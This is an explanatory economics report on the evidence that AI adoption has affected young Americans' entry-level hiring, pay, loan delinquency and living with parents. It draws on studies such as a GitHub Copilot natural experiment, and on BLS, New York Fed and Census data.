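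The best-known foreign evidence comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of workers' AI use to employment records. According to SIEPR, AI had changed how people spent their time at work but hadn't affected their employment, hours or earnings. Meng and Chen add that the study found no decline in early-career employment tied specifically to AI adoption. These results make it less likely that using AI automatically reduces jobs for beginners. They are weaker evidence about the United States, where labor rules and the pandemic boom differed from Denmark's.

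### A natural experiment with GitHub Copilot

*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird and colleagues, 2026) links adoption to a 3 to 5 percent higher monthly chance of hiring software engineers, mostly because of entry-level hires. Probabl's study of the same product, *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, reports a 6.6 percent higher chance of hiring entry-level staff who don't manage anyone. The study compares adopters with similar firms that didn't adopt, but the two groups may still have different plans for growth.

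The outcome is also limited because it measures only whether a firm hired anyone in a given month. A firm that cuts its hiring from ten beginners a month to six still counts as hiring.

Raymond and Dillon instead looked for a reason to adopt Copilot that was unrelated to a firm's growth. At large firms, legal, security and purchasing staff have to approve new software, and it is easiest to get them together when an existing contract is due for review. All 5,414 firms in the study already used GitHub to store and manage code, and had set their review dates before Copilot's business version launched in January 2023. A firm with an early review was therefore likely to get Copilot sooner than one with a late review, whether or not it was growing.

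A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and were hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical staff a month. The review didn't change whether most firms adopted, so the effect on the firms it led to adopt must be several times larger. For example, if reviews lead 20 of every 100 equally sized firms to adopt, and average hiring falls by 4 percent while the other 80 firms change nothing, those 20 firms must have cut hiring by 20 percent.

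Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduced quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29 percent, from about 55 people to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, while the number of experienced engineers hired didn't change. Separations and the total number of technical staff didn't change either. Firms also became choosier about experienced engineers, hiring people with about 1.3 more years of potential experience.

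The design depends on contract reviews affecting hiring only through Copilot. This assumption is supported by the fact that reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot existed, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals. A general budget freeze would have reduced non-technical hiring too.

This is the strongest evidence that AI has reduced hiring of beginners, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. In the July version, the estimated fall in technical hiring was 36 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 to 65 percent. The firms are large multinationals, and the results cover their workers worldwide. The study can't show whether AI affects beginners in accounting or customer service. The study period ends in June 2025, when Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions, whereas newer tools can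 complete whole programming tasks. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

Raymond and Dillon also estimate that wider problems in technical occupations account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022, which supports the other explanations for weak hiring.

### What employers report

Few employers say AI has changed the size of their workforce. In Census Bureau data cited by SIEPR in July 2026, 5 percent of firms reported any effect on employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80 percent of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity.

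Total employment can change even when as many firms add jobs as cut them. If ten small firms each add one person and ten large firms each cut 50, the net loss is 490 jobs.

Executives can also report no change in headcount while beginners lose opportunities. The average firm in Raymond and Dillon's study has about 8,000 employees, so hiring 16 fewer technical staff a quarter is only about 0.2 percent of its workforce. SIEPR notes that human resources executives see AI's effects more clearly in merged roles and in decisions not to hire.

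Expectations are more negative. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that American executives surveyed around November 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount by 1.2 percent over three years. Executives in four countries expected an average reduction of 0.7 percent. A small cut could still hurt beginners badly if firms make it by hiring less. For example, a firm with 1,000 employees that normally hires 30 beginners a year would hire 90 over three years. If it cut 12 jobs, or 1.2 percent, entirely by hiring fewer beginners, it would hire 78, which is 13 percent fewer.

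### Layoffs blamed on AI

Some companies attribute their layoffs to AI. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, gave AI as a reason for laying off 40 percent of its staff, according to Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. Snap and Cisco also cited AI when they announced layoffs, according to HRD's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*.

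A company that blames AI for layoffs could mean several things. AI may already do the work of the people laid off, or managers may expect it to do so soon. The company may also be cutting staff to pay for chips and software, in which case AI led to the layoffs but didn't replace anyone's work. SIEPR attributes some cuts to this need for cash and others to pandemic over-hiring. Investors may also prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people.

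Some technology leaders also doubt companies that blame layoffs on AI. According to press reports that SIEPR cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks companies are "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen calls AI a "silver bullet excuse" for overstaffed companies. Both profit from AI, so they have a reason to play down any jobs it eliminates.

Company statements alone can't show which explanation is right. A better test is whether the company still gets the same work done with fewer people, and whether AI now does the work of those who left. If the company later refills the same jobs or moves them abroad, AI probably wasn't the main reason for the job cuts.

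These layoffs probably explain little of the shortfall among young workers. Neither Hosseini and Lichtinger nor Raymond and Dillon found that separations rose at firms that adopted AI. Announcements of hiring freezes matter more for beginners. In 2023, for example, IBM said it would pause hiring for some jobs it expected AI to replace.

### What would reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because they cover different kinds of firms.

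| Study | Average employees per firm | Compared with | Result for beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | About 8,000 | Firms with later contract reviews | About 40% fewer junior software engineers hired |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | 546 (adopters) | Firms that never adopted | Junior employment 9% lower |
| Kharazian and colleagues, lighter spenders | 193 | Later lighter spenders | No clear change in number, slightly smaller share of staff |
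| Kharazian and colleagues, heavy spenders | 27 | Later heavy spenders | Entry-level employment 12% higher |

The employment results for beginners are worse at larger firms. AI may help small software companies grow fast enough to need more people, while big companies use it to do the same work with fewer recruits. The difference may also come from the studies' different methods, and small growing firms may have been about to hire anyway.

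Researchers could test this by applying one method to firms of every size. Raymond and Dillon point out that other AI vendors sell new products through contracts with fixed review dates, so the same approach could work for customer service or accounting software. Researchers would need records of each worker's age and start date, because résumés are often out of date and seniority levels are only estimates.

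Even a perfect study of firms that adopt AI would not show whether young people as a group lose jobs. Beginners whom large firms turn away may join smaller ones, and rivals that lose customers to an adopter may cut their own hiring. To measure the total effect, researchers would have to follow whole graduating classes across employers, including graduates who never find a job in their field.

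## Pay, income and debt of young adults

If employers want fewer beginners, beginners' pay might fall and more of them might miss loan payments. Inflation-adjusted pay for full-time workers in their early twenties fell in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but so did pay for most older groups. Student-loan delinquency has risen back to near its pre-pandemic level, mainly because the government started requiring payments again. Neither change is good evidence of an AI effect, although a fairly large effect could go undetected in these statistics.

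### Weekly pay by age

Private employers paid an average of $38.10 an hour in November 2026, 3.0 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Prices rose slightly faster, by 3.5 percent in the year to the third quarter.

Pay figures by age come from the CPS and cover full-time employees. The table compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) with the release for the same quarter of 2025. The last column adjusts for the 3.5 percent rise in prices.

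| Age | Median weekly pay, Q3 2025 | Median weekly pay, Q3 2026 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 24 | $771 | $773 | +0.3% | −3.1% |
| 20 to 24 | $796 | $802 | +0.8% | −2.7% |
| 25 to 34 | $1,150 | $1,173 | +2.0% | −1.4% |
| 35 to 44 | $1,385 | $1,414 | +2.1% | −1.4% |
| 45 to 54 | $1,377 | $1,407 | +2.2% | −1.3% |
| 55 to 64 | $1,322 | $1,376 | +4.1% | +0.6% |
| Everyone 16 and over | $1,214 | $1,232 | +1.5% | −1.9% |

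People aged 25 to 34 did about as well as people aged 35 to 54, so the younger group's loss of purchasing power doesn't need an explanation specific to young people.

Workers aged 20 to 24 did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be noise. Median pay for full-time teenage workers apparently rose by 9.6 percent in the same year, which is hard to believe. Pay for the whole group aged 16 to 24 rose by less than it did for either teenagers or 20- to 24-year-olds. This can happen because teenagers, who earn less, became a larger share of the group, and because the Bureau estimates each median from $50-wide pay bands.

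Only a quarter of the CPS sample answers the pay questions each month, so even the national median is erratic. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median pay rose 4.6 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, but 1.5 percent over the year to the third. Figures for workers aged 20 to 24 are even less reliable, because they make up only about one in 13 full-time employees.

Comparing 2026 with 2024 reduces the influence of any one unusual year. Median weekly pay, adjusted for inflation, changed as follows between the third quarters of 2024 and 2026.

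| | Ages 16 to 24 | Ages 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Men | −1.6% | −0.5% |
| Women | −6.1% | −1.1% |

Young women did much worse than the other groups. Their median pay was $720 a week in both years, while prices rose by more than 6 percent. In the ADP records, young women are more likely than young men to work in the jobs most exposed to AI, so the difference is consistent with an AI effect. But young women work in different industries from young men, and pay in those industries may have grown slowly for other reasons. The published figures don't divide young workers by occupation, so it isn't possible to tell from them whether pay fell in exposed jobs in particular.

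### Income growth in bank accounts

The weekly pay figures cover different people each year. The JPMorganChase Institute, the research arm of a large bank, instead measures how much each customer's income has changed since the year before. It adds up 12 months of take-home pay deposited in checking accounts, leaving out unemployment benefits and transfers between a person's own accounts, and reports the median change.

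This measure can also reflect time out of work. Someone who spends three months between jobs loses a quarter of a year's income, even if the new job pays the same as the old one. Weekly pay figures exclude that person while they have no job and show no change once they start the new job.

Real income growth at ages 25 to 29 slowed to 5.2 percent in September 2025, one of the slowest rates since the data began in 2011, according to Bloomberg's *Young US Workers See Downshift in Pay Gains Amid Job Scarcity* (2025). Their income still grew faster than that of older workers, because people usually get their largest raises early in their careers. In 2019, income growth at ages 25 to 29 was 9.7 percent, according to Axios' *Americans' income growth was weak this year, accounting for inflation* (2025).

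Much of this slowdown affected older workers too. Axios reports that median growth across all prime-age workers (25 to 54) fell from 4.6 percent in 2019 to 1.6 percent in the three months to October 2025. That is a fall of 3.0 points, compared with 4.5 points at ages 25 to 29, so about 1.5 points of the slowdown was specific to the younger group. The younger group's lead over workers in their 40s narrowed by somewhat more, 2 to 3 points. HR Dive reports that its growth was 6 to 7 points higher through most of 2022 and 4 points higher in 2025.

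The timing of the slowdown in income growth doesn't particularly suggest AI as the cause. Growth fell when inflation rose, recovered gradually during 2023 and 2024, and had leveled off by 2025, according to the JPMorganChase Institute's *Real income sustains weak trend cash liquidity remains stable*. A growing AI effect should have kept lowering it as more firms used AI. But the data end in October 2025 and cover all occupations together.

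Researchers at the Bank of America Institute suggest that young people's income is growing more slowly because fewer of them are changing employers. In early 2026, after-tax wages grew twice as fast for millennials who changed employers as for those who stayed, according to the institute's *Labor market update*.

But if that difference is typical, fewer job changes would explain only part of the slowdown. For example, if pay grows by 4 percent for people who stay in their jobs and 8 percent for people who change jobs, average growth is 5.2 percent when 30 percent of workers change jobs each year and 4.8 percent when 20 percent do. This large drop in job changes lowers growth by only 0.4 percentage points, unless people who change jobs also gain in later years.

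People can't change jobs if employers aren't hiring, so AI could be one reason for the fall in job changes, as could high interest rates or any other cause of weak hiring. Any effect of AI is probably smaller at these ages than among new graduates, since the ADP employment gap shrinks with age.

### Why average pay can miss lost jobs

Employers rarely cut salaries, and many hire graduates on fixed pay scales, so a firm that needs fewer beginners may hire fewer at the usual rate. But this is a weaker explanation for why pay might hold up despite falling demand when inflation is high, because firms can then cut real pay without lowering salaries. If a firm keeps its starting salary at $50,000 while prices rise by 3.5 percent, real pay falls by 3.4 percent. If demand for beginners had collapsed, pay freezes alone could have reduced their real pay substantially since 2022.

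Average pay can also rise because low-paid people have lost their jobs. If five young workers earn $1,000 a week and five earn $600, their average pay is $800. If the five lower-paid workers lose their jobs, the average among those still employed rises to $1,000, even though nobody's pay has increased.

| | Before | After three $600 jobs disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10 | 7 |
| Total weekly pay | $8,000 | $6,200 |
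| Average weekly pay | $800 | $886 |

Average pay rises by 11 percent although nobody got a raise, and the group as a whole earns 22 percent less.

This composition effect can also lower average pay. Jobs exposed to AI tend to pay more than other jobs, so if young people take jobs in shops instead of offices, their average pay falls even if no employer pays less than before.

The ADP figures put a rough limit on this second effect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the share of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed quintiles fell from 57 to about 52 percent. Anthropic found that the most exposed workers of all ages earned 47 percent more than unexposed ones. If the same gap separated the young workers' exposed jobs from their other jobs, the shift would lower the group's average pay by about 2 percent, or roughly half a percentage point a year. That is too little to see in weekly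 pay figures, which can swing by three points from one quarter to the next.

The group's total income could have fallen by more than average pay, because people without a job earn nothing and don't count in the average. On the same assumption about pay, and if nobody who missed out on an exposed job found other work, total income would be about 13 percent lower than if exposed jobs had kept pace. Like the upper limit on lost jobs, this figure is almost certainly too high. Still, average pay could look almost normal while young people as a group lost a lot of income.

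Household income is also an unreliable measure of how young adults are doing. The median was $83,730 in 2024, little different from 2023, according to the Census Bureau's *Income in the United States*. The Bureau groups households by the age of the householder, the person whose name is on the lease or deed, so a 24-year-old who lives with their parents counts as part of a middle-aged household. If low earners move back home, the typical income of the remaining young householders rises, and the movers' earnings are added to their parents' household income.

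AI can also raise pay in an occupation by removing its simplest tasks. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that this makes the remaining work more specialized, so fewer people can do it. A bookkeeper might split the week evenly between entering receipts and sorting out accounts that don't balance. If AI enters the receipts, a firm needs fewer bookkeepers and doesn't hire the beginner who would have started with that task. The bookkeepers it keeps must all be good at the harder work, and they can ask for more money.

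If AI instead took over the harder half of a job, more people could do it and pay would probably fall. Rising pay in an exposed occupation is therefore not a sign that beginners are safe.

The latest data on office and administrative support fit this account. Median full-time pay in these jobs rose by 3.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the number of full-time workers fell by 3.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the previous year both rose, pay by 5.6 percent and the number of workers by 8.5 percent, so the pattern is too recent to mean much. The figures also cover workers of all ages.

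### Pay in jobs exposed to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude from pay data in the ADP records that employers have adjusted how many people they employ rather than base pay. Young people's salaries in AI-exposed jobs have not fallen behind the way their employment has.

Base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of pay in technology and finance. Suppose a firm offers graduates a $90,000 salary and cuts its signing bonus from $20,000 to $5,000. A new hire's first-year pay falls by 14 percent, but base pay doesn't change. The study also leaves out graduates who could find only part-time work.

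Tucker, by contrast, found slightly slower earnings growth among young workers in the most exposed industries. Earnings in the QWI include bonuses as well as salaries, and the data don't record hours, so the slower growth could come from smaller bonuses, shorter hours or smaller raises. Both results could be right if employers left salaries alone but cut bonuses or hours.

Pay in jobs exposed to AI has stayed level or grown slightly more slowly, which fits the explanation that employment fell because employers wanted fewer beginners. If young people had lost interest in these jobs, employers would have had fewer applicants and probably would have offered more money. But other causes of weak hiring would affect pay in the same way, so this doesn't show that AI was responsible.

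### Student loans and the end of the payment pause

Americans owed $19.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, and payments were late on 5 percent of that debt. *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (Derby, 2026) describes this share as similar to conditions before the pandemic. The share was much higher for student loans, with 10.9 percent of the balance at least 90 days late.

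Government policy explains most of the recent changes in that figure. The dates below come from *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | The government paused payments on federal student loans and set interest to zero |
| October 2023 | Most borrowers had to make their first payment |
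| October 2024 | A 12-month period in which missed payments did not go on credit reports ended |
| First quarter of 2025 | Late student loans began to appear on credit reports |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | The first new defaults, which take 270 days of missed payments, appeared for about 1 million borrowers |
| First quarter of 2026 | Another 2.6 million borrowers defaulted |

The serious delinquency rate among people aged 18 to 29 was about 5 percent in the third quarter of 2025, more than double its level a year earlier and the highest of any age group, according to NewsNation's *Household debt hits record $18.6T as delinquencies remain elevated*. The doubling is mostly due to the return of late student loans to credit reports, which did not include them a year earlier. A comparison between 2024 and 2025 would therefore show a large rise in late payments even if borrowers' finances hadn't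 changed.

The same change affected the delinquent share of all household debt, which rose from 3.6 percent in late 2024 to 4.8 percent in late 2025, according to KPMG's *Households borrowed more at the end of 2025* (2026). Student loans were about 9 percent of household debt, and 9.6 percent of their balance was seriously late by the end of 2025, according to the New York Fed's *CDIAC Regional Economic Presentation* (2026). Seriously late student loans were therefore about 0.8 percent of all household debt, equal to roughly 70 percent of the rise.

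The share of student debt that is seriously late kept growing, from 9.4 percent in September 2025 to 10.9 percent a year later, although far fewer loans are becoming late. Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*, reports that the rate at which loans newly fell 90 days behind dropped from 14.26 to 7.72 percent. The late share can still grow because many borrowers who fall behind stay behind. For example, if $9.40 of every $100 was late at the start, another $7.70 became late and borrowers caught up on $6.20, then $10.90 would be late at the end. The 10.9 percent share is slightly below the pre-pandemic rate of 11.1 percent, so it doesn't suggest that borrowers are in unusual trouble.

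### Which borrowers fall behind

Young people have the highest delinquency rate on all their debts combined. On student loans, however, borrowers aged 50 and over were the most likely to become seriously late, according to Michigan Public (2026). The difference comes from the mix of debts each group owes. If 10 percent of student debt and 2 percent of other debt were late at every age, the group with the largest share of its debt in student loans would have the highest overall rate.

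| | Student loans | Other debt | Share of all debt that is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower aged 25 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 7.3% |
| Borrower aged 50 | $20,000 | $180,000 | 2.8% |

High delinquency among young adults is partly a result of not owning homes. People rarely fall behind on mortgages, so a large mortgage lowers the share of an older borrower's debt that is delinquent. A younger borrower without a mortgage can therefore look much worse, even when both are behind on the same amount.

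People who defaulted in late 2025 and early 2026 were 38.9 years old on average, 2.5 years older than those who defaulted in 2018 and 2019. The pause could explain part of that increase, since someone who would have defaulted in 2021 instead did so in 2025, four years older. But Liberty Street Economics found that the whole age pattern had changed, with a smaller share of defaults at ages 25 to 30 and a larger share at 50 and over. If a lack of entry-level jobs were the main reason for the defaults, they should have shifted toward younger borrowers.

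A default usually stays on a credit record for seven years and can make it harder for young people to get a car loan or a mortgage. Defaulted borrowers' average credit score fell by 91 points between the third quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2025. The government can also take part of a defaulted borrower's wages, but as of May 2026 it had suspended collections and had given no clear date for restarting them.

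### Credit cards, car loans and savings

Student loans are a poor guide to the effects of losing a job because their rules have changed so much, including a pause on payments. Credit cards and car loans had no comparable pause. The New York Fed calculates how much of each type of debt becomes at least 90 days late.

| Type of debt | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Student loans | 12.88% | 7.83% |
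| Credit cards | 6.93% | 6.97% |
| Car loans | 2.93% | 3.00% |
| Mortgages | 1.29% | 1.52% |
| All debt | 2.91% | 2.57% |

New credit card and car loan delinquencies hardly changed in a year when many more firms began using AI. This is weak evidence about young people, because the figures cover all ages and are based on dollars owed, not the number of borrowers. A 50-year-old who falls behind on $20,000 of credit card debt adds ten times as much to the credit card figure as a 23-year-old who falls behind on $2,000.

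Credit card delinquency had already risen sharply between 2022 and 2024. Derby reports that New York Fed researchers believe banks eased their standards during the pandemic and gave more new cards to people with low incomes and credit scores. Inflation and higher borrowing costs also made repayment harder, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Debt Sets $19.1 Trillion Record as Delinquencies Rise* (2026). The rise was largest in poorer neighborhoods. Workers in jobs exposed to AI earn more than average, so if AI were driving the increase, more of it would probably be in better-off areas.

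Young borrowers and people on low incomes contributed to the rise in delinquency at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *US Consumer Delinquencies Jump to Highest in Almost a Decade* (2026). But part of that rise came from student loans returning to credit reports.

Savings would normally cover a few months without work. The JPMorganChase Institute found in late 2025 that inflation-adjusted bank balances had stopped falling but were not growing. That finding covers households of all ages, and young adults have had less time to save.

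### What lost jobs could add to debt problems

Being out of work can lead to missed payments. A worker aged 20 to 24 on median pay loses about $21,000 before tax in six months without a job. But an increase in missed payments caused by AI would be small compared with the changes caused by loan policy. If AI left an extra 2 of every 100 young borrowers without work and half of them fell behind, the share of young borrowers in arrears would rise by one percentage point. By comparison, the share of student debt that was seriously late rose from almost nothing to more than 9 percent within a year when reporting of missed payments resumed.

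Debt figures also react slowly to unemployment, because graduates usually have six months before their first student-loan payment is due. Someone who finished college in May 2026 and never found a job would owe a first payment around December, be seriously late around March 2027 and default around September 2027. The debt figures for the third quarter of 2026 therefore contain almost no information about that year's graduates.

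Some graduates lose income to unemployment without ever being recorded as late on their student loans. Repayment plans based on income can set the monthly payment at $0 for people who earn very little, and parents may make the payments for others.

Loan policy will probably distort the next few years of data too. About 7 million borrowers were enrolled in SAVE, a repayment plan that ended after a legal challenge, and very few of them had started paying again by May 2026. Liberty Street Economics warns that a second wave of defaults could follow once they have to resume payments. A rise in delinquency in 2027 could easily be mistaken for a delayed effect of AI on young workers, even if the end of SAVE caused it.

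The New York Fed's published figures group borrowers by age, state and type of loan but not by occupation, so they can't show whether people in AI-exposed jobs are more likely to miss payments. A useful test would link credit records to borrowers' college majors or first jobs, then compare people of the same age with similar loans but different exposure to AI. The credit data behind these figures would suit such a study because they cover 5 percent of Americans who have a credit report and a Social Security number. According to the New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026), they also include everyone else at the same address who has a credit report, so researchers could check whether young people who fall behind on their debts are more likely to live with older adults, who may be their parents.

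## Living with parents and the cost of housing

A record 25.2 million Americans aged 18 to 34 lived with their parents in 2025, according to Realtor.com figures in REI INK's *Most Young Adults Living With Parents Are Employed*. Most of the rise in young adults living with their parents came before ChatGPT's release. The rise was also large among people in their early thirties, an age at which payroll records show no clear AI effect. Housing costs and later marriage explain the rise better than AI does. The newest Census figures show a jump in 2026, but lost jobs could explain only a small part of it.

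### One in three, one in five or one in six

Published figures differ mainly because they cover different age groups. The table uses Realtor.com's numbers for 2025. The share for ages 18 to 24 comes from MBA NewsLink's *Realtor.com*, and the share for ages 25 to 29 follows from the other figures.

| Age | Number living with parents | Share of age group |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 17.67 million | 57.6% |
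| 25 to 29 | 4.53 million | About 20% |
| 30 to 34 | 3.00 million | 12.7% |
| All 18 to 34 | 25.2 million | 33.0% |

Seven in ten of the people counted in the "one in three" headline are under 25, and many of them are students who live elsewhere for most of the year. The CPS counts unmarried students in college dormitories as living in their parents' home, according to a note in the Census Bureau's *Young adults living in the parental home*. The decennial census counts them in their dormitories. A student who moves from a shared apartment to a dormitory therefore appears in the CPS to have moved back in with their parents.

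The Census Bureau (2025) estimates that 16 percent of people aged 25 to 34 live in their parents' home. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College puts the share living with parents at nearly 20 percent, using the same yearly supplement to the CPS. Its figure is probably higher because it includes young adults who own or rent a home and have a parent living with them. Their share of the age group rose from 1.6 percent in 1996 to 4.0 percent in 2025, which is about the gap between the two estimates. The 16 percent figure is better for judging whether young people can afford to move out, because it excludes those who already have their own home.

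### Most of the rise came before ChatGPT

Living with parents became more common long before AI could have had any effect. The share of people aged 18 to 34 living with a parent rose from 20 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2007, before the Great Recession, according to Pew Research Center's *Living with a parent is the most common young adult living arrangement* (2016). Among people aged 30 to 34, the share rose from 7.1 percent in 2000 to 12.7 percent in 2025.

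Realtor.com also estimated how many people under 35 would be living with their parents if the rates of the early 2000s had continued. This removes the effect of population growth.

| Year | Actual number | Number at early-2000s rates | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 17.8 million | 17.7 million | 0.1 million |
| 2007 | 19.2 million | 18.7 million | 0.5 million |
| 2010 | 20.8 million | 19.4 million | 1.5 million |
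| 2015 | 23.0 million | 19.6 million | 3.4 million |
| 2019 | 23.5 million | 19.4 million | 4.0 million |
| 2021 | 24.3 million | 19.5 million | 4.9 million |
| 2025 | 25.2 million | 20.3 million | 4.86 million |

The excess was as large in 2021 as in 2025, so AI can't have created it. AI could still have kept it from shrinking after the pandemic. But co-residence also stayed high as the economy recovered from the Great Recession, when AI played no role, so there is little reason to think it would have fallen after the pandemic without AI.

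Other figures differ on the recent trend. Pro Builder's *Young Adults Are Headed Back Home* (2025) cites an analysis by the National Association of Home Builders, a trade group, in which the share of 18- to 34-year-olds living with their parents peaked at 34.5 percent in 2017, fell to 31.8 percent in 2023 and rose to 32.5 percent in 2024. Pew Research Center also found that the share at ages 25 to 34 had fallen since 2017, to 18 percent in 2023.

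In a Federal Reserve survey, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds living with their parents rose much more steeply, by 12 points since 2019 to 49 percent (Gioino, 2026, *49% of young adults live at home, up 12 points since 2019*). About half of that rise came after 2022, when the share was 43 percent, according to KOSI 101's *Is Your Adult Kid Moving Back In?* (2026). Realtor.com's counts imply only about 42 percent for the same ages in 2025. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed Hiring Lab, suspects that the Federal Reserve's wording inflates its figure, because parents may answer differently about a child in college depending on the time of year. That could explain a high share, but it would explain a rise only if people had started answering differently.

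The Census Bureau's newest tables also show an increase. In 2026, 60 percent of people aged 18 to 24 and 18 percent of those aged 25 to 34 lived in their parents' home (McFall 2026, *American family life has changed dramatically in 50 years*). The shares were 58 and 16 percent in 2025, and 57 and 16 percent in 2024 (Census Bureau 2024).

A two-point rise in one year at ages 25 to 34 would mean about 900,000 more people living with their parents. The true increase could be smaller, because a rise from 16.4 to 17.6 percent would also be rounded to 16 and 18. The 2026 survey also uses newer population estimates, which can change the share even if nobody moves. Still, this is the first clear sign in the Census tables of a rise in this age group since firms began using AI widely.

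### What higher housing costs explain

Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of the Center for Retirement Research used CPS data from 1996 to 2025 to study why more people aged 25 to 34 live with their parents. He separated "hosts", who own or rent the home or are married to someone who does, from "guests". Most of the growth came from young adults living as guests, usually of their parents, and most of it came after the Great Recession.

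Sanzenbacher concludes that higher rents, fewer vacant rental homes and general inflation may explain a substantial part of the increase in young adults living with their parents. Rent has the most direct effect. When few homes are vacant, landlords can turn away applicants with short work histories, and inflation makes it harder to save for a deposit. He thinks the unexplained part may be related to declines in marriage and fertility, whose effects are harder to measure.

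Realtor.com puts the median asking rent at $1,673 a month, or about $20,100 a year. The table gives a rough comparison of this rent with median full-time pay before tax for different age groups in the third quarter of 2025.

| Household | Yearly pay | Share of pay spent on rent |
|---|---|---|
| One worker aged 20 to 24 | $41,400 | 49% |
| One worker aged 25 to 34 | $59,800 | 34% |
| Two workers aged 25 to 34 | $119,600 | 17% |

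NAHB treats renters as cost-burdened if they spend at least 30 percent of their income on housing. By that standard, a typical full-time worker in either age group can't comfortably rent a typical home alone, but a couple easily can. Many people share a home or rent a cheaper one instead. *‘We are going to start looking a lot more like Europe’* (Burleigh, 2026) cites the research firm Zelman's finding that only 44 percent of people aged 20 to 39 could afford the median local rent. Yet only 22.4 percent of adults in their twenties and thirties live with their parents.

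Rents can't easily explain a rise since 2019 in young adults living with their parents. Asking rents were 17.9 percent higher than in 2019, or about 2.8 percent a year if the increase took six years, and pay may have kept up. Buying a home became much harder because the median listing price rose 34.4 percent to $430,000 and mortgage rates more than doubled from their pandemic lows to above 7 percent. With a 20 percent down payment, the monthly payment on a $430,000 home is about $1,450 at 3 percent and $2,290 at 7 percent. Renters who can't afford to buy stay in their apartments longer, which leaves fewer vacancies for people trying to move out of their parents' homes.

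In *Why do young adults coreside with their parents?*, Acolin, Lin and Wachter (2024) tried to measure how much of the long-run rise came from housing. Their method splits a change between two years into a part that measured conditions can explain and a part that they can't.

Suppose half of young people in expensive cities live with their parents, compared with 35 percent in cheap ones. If 30 percent of young people live in expensive cities, the national share is 39.5 percent. If more cities become expensive, so that 60 percent of young people live in expensive cities, the national share rises to 44 percent. If the actual share has risen to 49 percent, housing costs explain 4.5 points of the 9.5-point increase, and something else explains the other 5.

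Acolin and colleagues compared rents and house prices with incomes in each local market and found that affordability helped explain the increase in co-residence after 2000 but not before. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the main cause from 1960 to 2000 was that fewer young men were working or looking for work. Weak employment can therefore raise co-residence, though it doesn't seem to have been the main cause recently.

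Cooper and Luengo-Prado's *Household Formation over Time* compares two generations of young Americans, using surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. It finds that housing costs and the business cycle together could explain up to 70 percent of the difference in how readily the two generations set up their own homes. Some of that figure reflects weak job markets rather than housing costs.

The main problem with such comparisons is that expensive places differ from cheap ones in other ways. A young person who grew up in New York can look for many kinds of work while living with their parents, whereas someone from a small town may have to move away. *The Dynamics of Co-Residence, Wealth, and Family Formation* (Sze, 2025) tries to avoid this problem by using changes in rental affordability that were probably unrelated to young people's own circumstances, and finds that they had only a modest effect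 on co-residence. Housing costs therefore matter, but the largest estimates may overstate their effect.

### Expensive and affordable places

Young adults are generally more likely to live with their parents where housing is expensive. In 2024, 44 percent did so in New Jersey and 39 percent in California, compared with 12 percent in North Dakota, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Young Adults Are Once Again Moving Back Home* (2025). The share also tends to be higher in states where more renters are cost-burdened. The association benefits if people blame a housing shortage, but the pattern fits the academic research.

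Austin, Texas, is a popular example of the effects of building more housing. After the city relaxed its zoning laws and construction boomed, rents fell by as much as 22 percent in two years. In Austin, 6 percent of working adults live with their parents, compared with nearly 14 percent in San Antonio and 20 percent in Los Angeles, according to Fortune (2025). But Austin also attracts many young workers whose parents live elsewhere, so its share could have been low before rents fell. Comparing Austin's share before and after the building boom would be more convincing.

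Having more homes for sale isn't always enough for young adults to move out. *Going home for Thanksgiving?* (Gioino, 2026) reports that San Antonio had one of the largest increases in young adults living at home, even though active listings there are more than 40 percent above their pre-pandemic level. Realtor.com economist Hannah Jones says that higher-earning newcomers and existing owners are better placed to buy those homes than local young adults are.

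House prices also do not explain the latest regional changes. Carbonaro reports that prices have risen by about the same amount since 2019 in the Midwest (48.4 percent) and the Northeast (50.8 percent). In 2025, however, the share of young adults living with their parents rose by 1.4 percentage points in the Midwest and fell by 2.3 points in the Northeast. Part of this difference may be noise, because one-year changes within a region come from smaller samples than the national figures.

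### Later marriage

Marriage is by far the strongest predictor of living apart from one's parents in a model by NAHB (2026). Married young adults are more than four times as likely to live apart as otherwise similar unmarried ones. In this kind of model, "four times as likely" normally refers to odds. If 60 percent of unmarried people live apart from their parents, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Four times those odds is 6 to 1, so about 86 percent of otherwise similar married people would live apart.

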